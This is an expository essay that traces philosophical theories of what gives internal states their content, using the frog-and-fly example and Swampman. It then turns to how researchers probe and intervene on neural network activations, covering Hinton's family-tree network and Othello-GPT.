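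A critic can answer that the coin detector gets its aboutness from its designers, who had thoughts about quarters before they built it, whereas natural selection has no thoughts from which human intentionality could derive. Dennett agreed that selection has no thoughts. In a later paper, *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, he holds that it brings purpose into a purely physical world and makes excellent machines without knowing how to make them. Human intentionality can then be original in the sense that no earlier mind supplied it, and still depend on the history that gave brain states their functions.

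This answer keeps a version of the distinction but redraws it, between states that get their functions from a process without thoughts and states that mean something only because someone has assigned them a meaning. The baseball machine's symbols are of the second kind. A machine whose internal states took shape through long training is harder to classify, because people choose what to train it on but usually do not decide what any particular state will stand for.

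### Harnad: learning Chinese from a dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepted that manipulating symbols is not enough, and asked what else a machine would need. He compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads to other entries, and the reader never learns what any of them means. People have deciphered ancient scripts from texts alone, but they already knew another language and a good deal about the world. A computer that starts with only symbols is more like a person who has to learn a first language from the dictionary. Locke had similarly argued that not every word can be defined.

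The symbol grounding problem is how the symbols in a system could have a meaning that belongs to the system and does not come from the people who interpret it. Harnad proposed to build symbols up from two kinds of sensory representation:

- Iconic representations are copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses. They enable a system to judge whether two things look alike.
- Categorical representations keep only the features that distinguish one category from others that it might be confused with. They enable a system to identify an animal as a horse, and they come from feature detectors, some innate and some learned.

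The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, and the system can combine them into descriptions of things it has never encountered. If it can already recognise horses and stripes, and someone tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. Locke thought people who know the colours could learn what a rainbow is in much the same way. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn which features mark a category.

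Harnad's proposal differs from the robot reply, which attaches a camera and motors to an already complete program. His system has no separate set of symbols to attach them to. It combines symbols partly by their shapes, as any computer does, and partly by the sensory categories they name.

This keeps the dictionary definitions from going in circles, since the meaning of some symbols no longer depends on other symbols. It does not yet explain why a dog detector that responds to a horse in poor light has made an error. Harnad expected systems to learn their categories by trial and error, and the consequences of getting a category wrong might supply a standard for error. If eating one kind of mushroom makes an animal ill and eating another does not, the animal's detector has the function of telling them apart, however anyone interprets it.

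## 1981–2018: theories of what gives an internal state its content

The brain cells that help trigger a frog's strike usually respond to flies, but they also fire when someone flicks a small dark pellet past the frog, and the frog snaps at it. If their firing represents a fly, the frog is wrong about the pellet, whether or not anyone is watching. From the 1980s on, philosophers tested theories of content on this example. They wanted to explain what makes the firing right or wrong without assuming that anything already had content, since that would only explain one case of content by another.

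The simplest proposal is that the firing represents whatever it regularly occurs with. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, points out that vision researchers seem to reason this way. They call a structure in a frog's brain a motion detector because it becomes active when something moves in front of the frog. Cummins groups Locke, Fodor and Dretske under the heading of covariance. This fits Locke's account of how simple ideas conform to things, though the later theories don't depend on consciousness or God. Dretske started from the mathematics of communication.

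### Information with a probability of one

That mathematics measures amounts of information. A throw of a fair die settles which of six equally likely things will happen, and so generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. The number does not reveal what anyone could learn from the throw. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske set out to define the information that a particular signal carries, and Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates the definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

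P(s is F | r, k) = 1, but P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given its reading, the probability of petrol in the tank is 1. The connection must also be lawful. If two telephones always rang together by coincidence, neither would carry information about the other.

Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could make it 0.91 likely that a ball is red and 0.91 likely that it is heavy, but less than 0.9 likely that it is both. The signal would carry each piece of information but not both together. Second, information could disappear along a chain. If each of two links preserves a message with probability 0.91, and they fail independently, the chain preserves it with probability of only about 0.83. Third, no lower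 threshold seems to be enough for knowledge. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

If flies cause 95 of every 100 firings of the frog's cells and pellets cause the other 5, the probability of a fly given a firing is 0.95. The firing therefore never carries the information that a fly is there, even when one is. It does carry the information that there is a fly or a pellet, because the probability of one or the other is 1, and that information is true every time. If shadows also began to trigger the cells, the firing would carry the information that there was a fly, a pellet or a shadow. The firing always indicates something correctly, whatever causes it, so the frog could never be wrong if the firing's content were simply the information it carries.

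The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, replied that Dretske was mistaken to require a probability of 1, though he did not think the mistake ruined the general plan. A lower threshold would allow a signal to be wrong, but it would not determine what the signal is about, because at a threshold of 0.9 the firing would indicate both "a fly" and "a fly or a pellet".

### A fly, a pellet or a pattern on the retina

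Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem. A theory has to explain why the firing means "fly" and not the disjunction "fly or pellet". The problem also arises without mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who thinks of a dog because another person asks what kind of animal is called Fido. The question caused the thought, but the thought is not about the question.

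The distance problem arises from the chain of causes between the fly and the cells. The fly reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the pattern sets off signals in the optic nerve. The cells' firing covaries with each of these, usually more closely than it does with flies. If the firing is about the pattern on the retina, the frog is right about the pellet too, because the pellet produces such a pattern. Scientists face a similar choice when they describe what a brain cell represents. Baker and colleagues point out that a cell known as an edge detector could equally be said to represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, or part of a texture.

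Counting only what causes the firing under normal conditions still leaves more than one candidate for its content. That rule excludes drugs and dim light, but a pellet triggers the cells in good light, and so does the pattern on the retina. In people, at least, it is hard to deny that some internal states represent distant objects. Someone who sees a chair across the room walks over and sits on it, which would make little sense if their internal state represented only a pattern of light.

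### Dretske: what a state was recruited to indicate

Teleosemantics explains the content of an internal state in terms of functions. On most versions, a thing's function is what natural selection or a similar process favoured it for doing. A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because natural selection preserved earlier hearts for doing so. On these versions, a state misrepresents when something in its functioning goes wrong or outside conditions are unsuitable.

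In his 1981 book, Dretske suggested that a state gets its content during a period of learning. Fodor objected that there is no principled point at which learning stops. He also argued that a learner who mistakes a fox for a dog just after training ends would have made the same mistake if the fox had appeared during training. It therefore seems just as accurate to say that the learner learned to detect dogs or foxes as to say that it learned to detect dogs. Appealing to what the teacher had in mind would settle the matter, but the theory would then assume the aboutness it was meant to explain.

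By 1988 Dretske was proposing, roughly, that a state represents a condition if some process recruited the state to cause a movement because it indicated that condition. The frog's cells might then have the function of indicating flies even when a pellet sets them off. But Dretske had found a difficulty with this idea in bacteria, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes his example. Certain marine bacteria avoid oxygen using tiny internal magnets, which direct them towards magnetic north and so down into the sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

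In 1986 Dretske proposed that only creatures able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing have states with a definite content. If a creature can always learn another way to detect flies, he argued, the content of its state cannot be a fixed list of nearby causes. Barry Loewer replied that learning ends at death, so every creature's list is finite. Dretske later required learning only for the kind of content that explains behaviour. A bird that learns from one bad meal to avoid a kind of butterfly has a state with such content, because the state came to control the bird's behaviour as a result of what it indicated. A frog's snap is inborn, so it cannot be explained this way. The frog's cells may still represent something, but Dretske's theory does not settle whether that is a fly, a small dark moving thing or a pattern on the retina.

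Fodor raised another difficulty about the strict definition of information. If the cells were recruited because they indicated flies, the definition requires that a fly was present every time they fired during recruitment. It is doubtful that this was true of any ancestral frogs.

### Fodor: one law that depends on another

Fodor had devised a teleological theory himself, but quickly gave it up. His alternative, asymmetric dependence, makes no appeal to history or function. He begins with the thought that foxes cause a person's dog state only because people mistake them for dogs, whereas dogs would cause it even if foxes did not. On his theory, a state means X if:

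1. it is a law that Xs cause the state;
2. anything else that causes the state does so only because Xs do, and Xs do not depend on it in the same way;
3. this dependence holds at the present time, and is not a matter of which connection came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, but their salivation does not mean food.

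Applying the theory to the frog means asking which connections would survive if others broke. If flies turned white and stopped triggering the cells, pellets would still trigger them. If the cells stopped responding to small dark moving things, neither flies nor pellets would trigger them. Both connections depend on the response to small dark moving things, so the firing seems to mean that such a thing is present, which would make the frog right about the pellet.

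The same test implies that the firing is about the pattern that small dark things cast on the retina, rather than the things themselves. If they began to cast a different pattern, they would no longer trigger the cells, but the old pattern still would. People can recognise a dog by many sights and sounds, so no single pattern plays this role for them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that there may then be no law on which all the others depend, and so no content at all. An electrode could also trigger a brain state directly, whether or not dogs or flies ever did, which would violate the second condition.

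The most serious objection is that the theory does not explain why the dependence holds. Foxes trigger the state only because dogs do, and the natural explanation is that the state means dog and people mistake foxes for dogs. Fodor cannot use that explanation, because the dependence is supposed to produce the meaning.

### Millikan: what the strike needs

Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher, explained a state's content by its consumers, the animals or mechanisms that respond to it, rather than by its causes. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving has helped beavers survive when there was danger, so the splash means danger, even if most splashes are false alarms. David Papineau, who developed a related theory at the same time, applies the idea to monkey calls in *Teleosemantics* (2016). On his account, a call is true if it occurs in the circumstance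 in which the hearers' response would help them survive.

In the frog, the consumer is the mechanism that catches prey. When a strike helped frogs to survive and reproduce in the past, it did so because there was food in front of them. On Millikan's theory, the firing therefore means that there is frog food there, and the frog is wrong about the pellet. Covariance could not explain why this was an error. The theory does not require the cells to be reliable, as long as they were right often enough for the strikes to benefit frogs overall.

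But other things were necessary too, such as oxygen for the frog and gravity for the strike. Millikan can exclude these because content includes only what varies with the firing, and they do not. That answer is less helpful when the fly carries a disease or a crow is standing behind the frog, since the strike might then do more harm than good. Critics conclude that on her theory the firing means something absurdly specific, such as uninfected food with no crow nearby. Light and retinal patterns were also necessary for the frog to feed, so she may not have solved the distance problem either.

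Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to illustrate another problem with Millikan's theory. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things trigger and that they enjoy. These kimu began to climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This kept them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spread. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means "fewer snorf this way" rather than "red", and she accepts this. But if someone planted a red flag among a pack of snorf, the kimu would walk eagerly towards it. They may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. It seems odd to explain their behaviour by a content they have no way of detecting.

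### Neander: what the visual system responds to

Karen Neander's theory assigns a content that the frog can detect, because it bases content on the function of the system that produces the state. Selection favoured the frog's visual system for responding to small, dark, moving things. It could not have favoured the system for responding to nutritional value, because the system never did so. The firing therefore means that there is something small, dark and moving. By the same reasoning, the kimu's brain state means red.

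Neander deals with the distance problem by distinguishing means from ends. The visual system was selected for responding to light from small dark things as a means of responding to the things themselves, not the reverse, so its firing is about the things and not the light. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier argues that Neander's 2017 version of the theory, on which a state has the function of being caused by what it represents, assigns different contents from theories on which the state has the function of covarying with what it represents.

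On Neander's theory, the frog correctly represents the pellet as small, dark and moving. Error is still possible, because a frog with damage to part of its brain will snap at an experimenter's hand or its own legs. Neander thinks the theory fits the science of vision, which explains how animals detect the visible features of things before it explains how they detect hidden ones. However, the theory covers only perception. Tomorrow can't cause a thought about tomorrow, so Neander needs another account of how such thoughts get their content.

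### Whether the frog has a definite content

Fodor argued that natural selection could not determine whether a frog's internal state represents flies or small dark moving things. If all the small dark moving things in a pond are flies, a frog that snaps at them does exactly as well under either description. Defenders of teleosemantics replied that selection favours a trait for some of its effects and not others, even when those effects always occur together. Hearts thump whenever they pump, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so thumping is not a function of the heart.

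This is a good reply about hearts, but it does not settle the frog case. Ancestral frogs got food by detecting small, dark things, and the detection was useful because it got them food, so both contributed to selection. Nicholas Agar proposed combining the two, so that the firing means small, dark, moving food. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the many answers to Fodor's objection is convincing.

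Dennett and Papineau think that a simple creature's states may not have fully definite content, and for frogs this seems right. Millikan and Neander can agree on all the facts about the frog's ancestors and its present behavior, and still differ over which part of that history to call the content. If a frog could learn to spit out pellets, and then to inspect small dark things before striking, there would be more reason to distinguish what it detects from what it is looking for. People do make such distinctions, so a theory of human thought cannot leave open which of these a thought represents.

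### Structural correspondence

The theories so far apply to one state at a time. On a theory of structural correspondence, a system represents things because relations within it match relations among those things, as in Descartes's compass and Craik's models. In the frog's optic tectum, a part of the brain, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, and the frog aims its strike accordingly.

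A match by itself is too easy to find. Any five cells can be paired one-to-one with any five places in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. For any of these pairings, we can call two cells "adjacent" whenever the places paired with them are adjacent. The relation among the cells then matches the relation among the places perfectly, by definition, and the same would be true of five pebbles. The match becomes interesting only if the relation among the cells affects what the system does, so that the system exploits the match.

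An experiment on real frogs shows why this matters for error. In the 1940s the American neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated frogs' eyes by 180 degrees. Afterwards, a frog would strike downwards at a fly above it, and it did not learn to correct its aim. Rotating a map leaves the distances on it unchanged, so the pattern of neighbouring cells still matched the scene as well as before. The frog was wrong because the rest of its brain kept using each cell as a guide to the place it had responded to before the rotation.

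A theory of structural correspondence therefore needs something to determine how the system is supposed to use the match. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option is that the system was adapted to exploit a particular match, and Millikan intended her theory to be of this kind. In later work Cummins seems to have held instead that functions determine only what a representation is aimed at, while its structure determines how it presents that thing. This separates the two things Arnauld accused Descartes of confusing. For example, a map can be aimed at one town but have a structure that fits another.

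### Shea: a task and a relation the system exploits

In 2018 the British philosopher Nicholas Shea combined functions with exploited relations in a theory he called varitel semantics. It has two main parts:

- A task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and conditions, and that some process has stabilised. Natural selection can stabilise an outcome, and so can learning from feedback, or the contribution an outcome makes to keeping an organism alive. Deliberate design can also give a system a task.
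- An exploitable relation connects states inside the system to things outside it. It may be a correlation or a structural correspondence.

The content of a state depends on which relation explains how the system performs its task. The frog's task is something like catching food, and it catches prey in many positions and at many speeds. The firing correlates with food, with small dark things and with patterns on the retina. The correlation with food at a certain place seems to explain most directly why striking there fed frogs, so the frog would be wrong about the pellet. The arrangement of cells in the tectum explains how the frog aims.

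The theory has two advantages over the earlier ones. A correlation or match gives a state content only if the system needs it for a task, so tree rings do not represent a tree's age. The theory also requires something inside the system to stand in a useful relation to the world, so a function alone is not enough. Its weak point is the notion of what best explains success. A biologist explaining why frogs survived may mention food, while one explaining how they find it may mention small dark things. Unless one explanation is better whatever the explainer's interests, content will depend partly on those interests.

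### Swampman

If an internal state's content depends on its history, a thing with no history has no states with content. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact physical duplicate of him. This duplicate, Swampman, would walk to Davidson's house and talk about philosophy, and Davidson's friends would not notice a difference. But no part of Swampman was selected for anything, so according to most teleological theories his brain states have no functions and therefore no content.

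Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. Dretske tried to weaken this intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the level of fuel in its "tank". He argued that the gauge isn't broken, even though it seems to be, because nobody designed it to do anything. Millikan and Neander answered that their theories concern what content really is, as chemistry concerns what water really is. On their view, Swampman's states can look like thoughts without being thoughts, just as a liquid on Twin Earth can look like water without being water.

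These answers are more convincing about fuel gauges than about minds. If consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain, then Swampman has the experience of seeing red that Davidson would have had, and it presumably seems to him that something is red. It is hard to deny that this seeming has content. Dretske avoided the difficulty by denying that Swampman is conscious, but few people who had just spoken to Swampman would accept that.

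Shea's answer is more moderate. As Landau and Keren describe it, he grants that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they start to acquire content once Swampman begins to interact with his surroundings and learn from the results. Similarly, if a frog formed by accident, its first snap would be neither right nor wrong about anything. After some weeks of living on the flies it caught, it would have a history of success that could give its states content. His account still denies content to Swampman's first words, but it doesn't require millions of years of evolution.

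A neural network would resemble Swampman if its random starting weights happened to equal those of a trained network. An ordinary copy of a trained network is not a Swampman, because its weights come from the original's training.

### Whether the theories presuppose a user

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a different objection about origins. Teleosemantics explains what a state is about by what selection favoured it for doing. But selection could favour the state only because some mechanism already responded to it in an organised way. Wu argues that this organised use is part of what makes something a representing system, so the theory starts with a system that already represents. Any explanation of how that system arose will appeal to an earlier organised user, and so on. Wu compares this to explaining the first thing that ever replicated by appealing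 to genetic replication.

Wu argues that teleosemantics postpones the question of how a physical system first comes to represent anything, not that the theory is false. The objection also applies to Dretske, whose learning period requires a system that can already learn, and to Shea, who looks for content within a suitable architecture.

A defender could describe the first user without mentioning content. Suppose a mutation linked a cell that happened to respond to passing specks to a muscle that happened to move the mouth. At first, the cell's firing simply caused the muscle to move. This sometimes brought in food, so the link spread, and from then on the cell had a function that it could fail to perform. The muscle never had to treat the cell's firing as being about anything, so the regress stops if such a history is possible.

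Wu would probably say that the result is not yet a representation in the demanding sense. Wu requires that a system be sensitive to what its states are about, and that its own organisation, not just an outside observer, register when they are wrong. The frog does poorly by this standard because it may keep snapping at pellets that never feed it. The disagreement is partly about how much to require of a representation. The definition used here requires only that a state have a standard of correctness, which the system itself may never notice, but Wu is right that such a state falls far short of a thought.

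### Where a machine's functions could come from

Few of these theories require functions to come from natural selection over generations, a requirement that would exclude computers from having content of their own. Neander's definition of biological functions mentions inherited traits, and Kim Sterelny confined his theory to innate representations. But Dretske allowed functions to come from conditioning, Papineau from learning, and Millikan from the spread of habits and ideas through a culture. Shea allows both learning and design. Landau and Keren conclude that a language model's lack of an evolutionary past need not prevent its states from having content.

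A function that comes only from an engineer's intentions gives a state derived intentionality, like that of the coin detector. Learning might supply functions without anyone's thoughts, as Dennett held that natural selection does. Justin Garson has proposed that selection could include any process that retains some things rather than others because of what they do, even if nothing reproduces. Training a neural network arguably qualifies. It usually calculates which changes to the weights would reduce the error and makes them, rather than trying out variants and discarding the failures, but internal states that help reduce the error still persist for that reason.

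People choose the goal of training, but they don't decide what each part of a model will respond to, just as someone who breeds dogs to herd sheep doesn't decide what each cell in a dog's brain will respond to. A harder question is whether the functions of a model that learns only from text could involve the things people wrote about, or only the words. Training rewards the model for predicting words, so this is the same distance problem as whether a state in a frog's brain represents the fly or the pattern on the frog's retina.

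## 1986–2026: what neural networks learn and how their internal states are tested

In 1986 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton trained a small neural network on facts about two invented families. None of the facts mentioned generations or branches of a family, but after training, some of the network's units responded to these features. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) contrasted this with earlier demonstrations, in which the experimenter had chosen the pattern of activity that stood for each concept.

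### The family-tree network

One family is English and the other Italian. Each has twelve members, and the two trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relationships, such as father, wife and nephew, connect the members, giving 104 facts of the form "Colin has an aunt, Jennifer". The network receives the first person and the relationship, and has to supply the second person.

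The network in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) has a separate input unit for each of the 24 people, so the input makes Colin no more like his sister than like an Italian stranger. These units feed into only six units in the next layer. That is too few for each person to have their own, and the network does better if people who appear in similar facts produce similar patterns.

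Each unit j squashes the weighted sum x of its inputs into an output y between 0 and 1, with w for the weights:

xⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢwⱼᵢ, yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

The error E is half the sum of the squared differences between the outputs and the correct answers. Back-propagation calculates how much E would change if each weight changed slightly. It starts at the output units, where the differences are known, and works backwards, because an earlier unit affects the error only through the units it feeds. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

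Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

Here ε sets the size of the step. Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, going through them 1,500 times. They also shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each change, so a weight stayed large only if it kept helping to reduce the error.

Of the six units that dealt with people, one came to distinguish the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. Most units responded almost identically to an English person and their Italian counterpart, so what the network learned about one family carried over to the other. The network also gave the right answers for the four facts left out of its training.

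Features like these are useful because they support general rules. If one unit is active for old people, another can combine it with "has husband" to predict that the husband is old, a rule that covers many marriages. Hinton noticed that describing units this way raises awkward questions about whether the network understands what "old" means, and pointed out that one can avoid them by listing the people for whom the unit is active.

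The network had learned the structure of the facts, but the same training would have worked for any other 24 things related in the same pattern. Only the researchers' labels connect the units to families. The test was also small, with only four new facts. Still, training had given some units a function that nobody had assigned to them, and the question is whether that function is to represent something.

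### Arguments for doing without representations

When Hinton's network appeared, some philosophers and engineers already doubted that minds need representations. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Rorty attacked the idea that the mind is a mirror whose reflections philosophers check for accuracy. He thought Locke had confused explaining how a person comes to hold a belief with justifying it. Light from a tree may explain why someone believes a tree is there, but people justify the belief by giving reasons to one another, not by comparing an inner copy with the tree. This is a good objection to early modern representationalism, but it has little force against the modern kind. Rorty did not object to psychologists explaining behaviour by internal states, provided that nobody treated those states as the foundations of knowledge.

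The roboticist Rodney Brooks had a more practical complaint about the many earlier robots that used their cameras to build a model of the room, planned a route through it, and only then moved. His *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) described robots built in layers, each linking sensing directly to action. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards distant places it could see. No layer kept a map for the others to use. Brooks's slogan was "the world is its own best model", which Barenholtz quotes in *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality*.

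Brooks showed that a robot can avoid a chair without a model of the chair, because it can sense the chair whenever it needs to. The approach is less promising for things that are absent. A person who plans tomorrow's journey, or wonders what would have happened on the other road, cannot look at what they are thinking about. Similarly, a language model that receives only text can almost never sense the things the text describes.

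Tim van Gelder, an Australian philosopher, offered the most discussed example in 1995. James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close a valve, which reduces the steam. A computer doing the same task might measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed and calculate a correction. The governor goes through no such steps. Its arms obey the equation

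d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

where θ is the angle of the arms, ω the engine's speed, n the gearing, g gravity, l the length of the arms and r friction. When the angle is steady and the arms are out, the two terms in sin θ must balance, which gives cos θ = g/(l n²ω²). Each speed then goes with one angle. While the speed is changing, however, the arms lag behind it and the match fails. Van Gelder concluded that the arms do not represent the speed. Arms and engine continuously influence each other, and the equation describes this fully without mentioning representation.

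The lag is a weak reason to deny that the arms represent the speed, since a thermometer also lags behind the temperature. William Bechtel replied that the arms do stand in for the speed, because they carry information about it and are used to control the valve for that reason. He was right that this explains why Watt's governor has arms. But if this is enough for representation, many ordinary mechanisms contain representations.

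William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), asked what a state has to do to work as a representation and not only as a cause. His cautionary example was the firing pin of a gun, which moves when somebody pulls the trigger and sets off the cartridge. The pin carries information about the trigger, and the gun needs it, but we gain nothing by saying that it represents the trigger. Ramsey thought the same of cells that merely respond to something and pass the signal on, and of most hidden units in neural networks.

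Ramsey thought maps were different. Suppose two toy cars have to follow a winding track. One has rods at the sides that turn the wheels when they touch a wall. The other has a pin that runs along a groove inside the car, and the bends in the groove turn the wheels. We can explain the rods as a chain of causes. To explain why the groove gets the car round the track, we have to mention that its bends match the bends in the track. If they didn't match, the car would crash because the groove was wrong. A state meets Ramsey's demand if the system succeeds because the state is a good stand-in for something else.

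### The same doubts about language models

*Rethinking intelligence*, a conference abstract from the University of Luxembourg, applies such doubts to language models. It rejects the idea that real intelligence requires representations whose content causes behaviour. Psychologists and engineers already define intelligence without mentioning representation. When a pattern of activations changes what a model writes, the activations' numerical values cause the change, whatever they represent. On this view, researchers who say what a pattern represents are choosing a convenient description, and they would do better to judge intelligence by criteria such as successful behaviour and the conditions under which a system learned.

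The abstract may well be right about intelligence, but its point about causes proves less than it seems to. The groove turns the wheels by its shape alone, but its match with the track still explains why the car stays on the track. In the same way, content can help explain success without being an extra cause.

Elan Barenholtz, a computational psychologist, denies that either brains or language models contain a model of the world. He argues that brains exist to produce behaviour, and that if the senses deliver enough information to reconstruct the world, a brain could act on that information directly. On this view, how far away a door looks is a cue for how to move rather than part of a picture of the room. He thinks a language model similarly produces one word after another without storing facts.

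As Barenholtz suggests, an intermediate stage can't add information, but it can make information easier to use. The later stages of vision do this with signals from the eye. Similarly, the intermediate lines in long division add no information to the problem, but most people need them to solve it. Researchers can test whether a trained network builds such a stage.

### How researchers test an internal state

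In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, the system must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the feature. Millière and Buckner illustrate the criteria with grammatical number, using sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table".

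To test for information, researchers record the activations just before the verb in thousands of sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural. They then train a probe on these recordings. If h is the list of activations, the simplest kind of probe computes

s = w·h + b

and reads the subject as plural when s is positive. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that give the fewest mistakes. Researchers then try the probe on new sentences. These should include many in which the nearest noun differs in number from the subject, as "cabinet" does from "keys". Otherwise a probe that had found only the number of the nearest noun would look just as good.

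An accurate probe may have learned the task itself instead of revealing what the network represents. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "keys" might always count as type 4 and "cabinet" as type 9. These labels are unrelated to the language, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. When Hewitt and Liang looked for parts of speech, a simple linear probe and a more complex one did about equally well, but the complex probe did almost as well on the random labels too, so its high accuracy was poor evidence about the network. Another check is to run the same probe on an untrained network with random weights, which also carries information about its input, in scrambled form.

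To test for use, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Replacing h with

h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w

takes away everything in h that the probe responds to, so that it gives the same reading for every sentence. If the model now gets verbs wrong that it used to get right, it was probably relying on what the researchers removed. They should also remove something else of the same size, to make sure that any damage of that amount would not have had the same effect. Millière and Buckner report that when Lasri and colleagues erased information about number in 2022, the model got worse at making verbs agree.

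The size of a change to a model's internal state also affects what the test shows. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an experiment on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's researchers had found a feature that became most active when a text or image involved the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this to show that the system exploits the feature. The result shows that the feature can drive the output, but the feature never reaches such a value in ordinary use, so smaller changes are better evidence of what it normally does.

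The last test looks for the cause of a model's errors. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject in 100 sentences, and the probe reads "plural" in 90 of them. The model may have made those errors because it encoded the subject as plural, or the probe may be wrong. Researchers can check by shifting the activations until the probe reads "singular". If the model then writes singular verbs, the wrong encoding probably caused the errors. If the probe had read "singular" from the start, the fault would lie in a later stage that failed to use the correct value.

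### What the tests leave open

A pattern can pass the tests for information and use without being a representation. The governor's arms would pass both, since one can read the engine's speed from them and change it by moving them. Millière and Buckner therefore look to a network's training for a standard of correctness, because the test for error would make no sense without one.

Beckmann and Queloz discuss a sceptic who expects correlations like these, because any system that predicts a complex process well has to compress it, and efficient compression produces internal variables that correlate with variables in the process. The sceptic is right that a correlation alone does not show that a state is a representation. But a state can be a representation even if compression explains how it arose, just as a frog's cells that respond to flies can represent flies even though evolution explains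 why the frog has them.

The tests may also fail to show which of two contents a pattern has. Before the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are", the pattern might stand for "the subject is plural" or for "the next verb should be plural". To distinguish these, researchers need a sentence with a plural subject and a verb that has no separate plural form, such as "The keys to the cabinet fell". If the pattern is still there after "fell", and changing it turns a later "they" into "it", then the pattern concerns the subject and not just the next verb. Such experiments can rule out some alternatives but cannot test them all.

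### Othello: a board learned from lists of moves

It is hard to know what the internal states of a language model trained on the whole internet should match. In a study presented in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model on the board game Othello. Two players place discs, black on one side and white on the other, on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then turn over, so a disc may change colour many times in a game.

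Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network of the same type as a language model, to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves such as "F5, D6, C3". One version learned from about 20 million games in which a program had picked each legal move at random, and another from about 140,000 championship games. Neither version was given the rules, a picture of the board or any information that a board existed. The version trained on random games made an illegal move its top prediction about 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. When the researchers removed one of the four possible openings from the training data, the model still made almost no illegal predictions in games that began with that opening, so it had not just memorised games.

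They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about 20 per cent of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at best, compared with about 26 per cent on the untrained network. This suggests that the network learned to encode the board in its activations during training, though perhaps in a complicated form.

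Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found later in 2023 that Othello-GPT represents the board in a simple form, and that earlier probes had used the wrong labels by sorting discs into black and white. The model predicts both players' moves in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on which are black. Linear probes trained to sort squares into "mine", "theirs" and "empty" were right more than 99 per cent of the time in the later layers.

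The difference follows from how linear probes work. If the activations point one way for "mine" and the other way for "theirs", the direction that goes with black on one turn goes with white on the next. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is theirs and white is to move. A linear probe computes a single weighted sum, which cannot express this either-or condition, but a probe with an extra layer can. Coding discs as "mine" or "theirs" is also simpler, because one set of rules for trapping discs serves both players.

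To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues took positions from games and changed the activations until the probe read one disc as having the opposite colour. If the altered board had, say, nine legal moves, they compared these with the model's nine most probable moves and counted those wrongly included and those wrongly left out. Without the change in activations, the model's predictions suited the original board and averaged 2.68 mistakes when compared with the legal moves on the altered board. After the change, the average was 0.12. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding or subtracting the direction for "mine".

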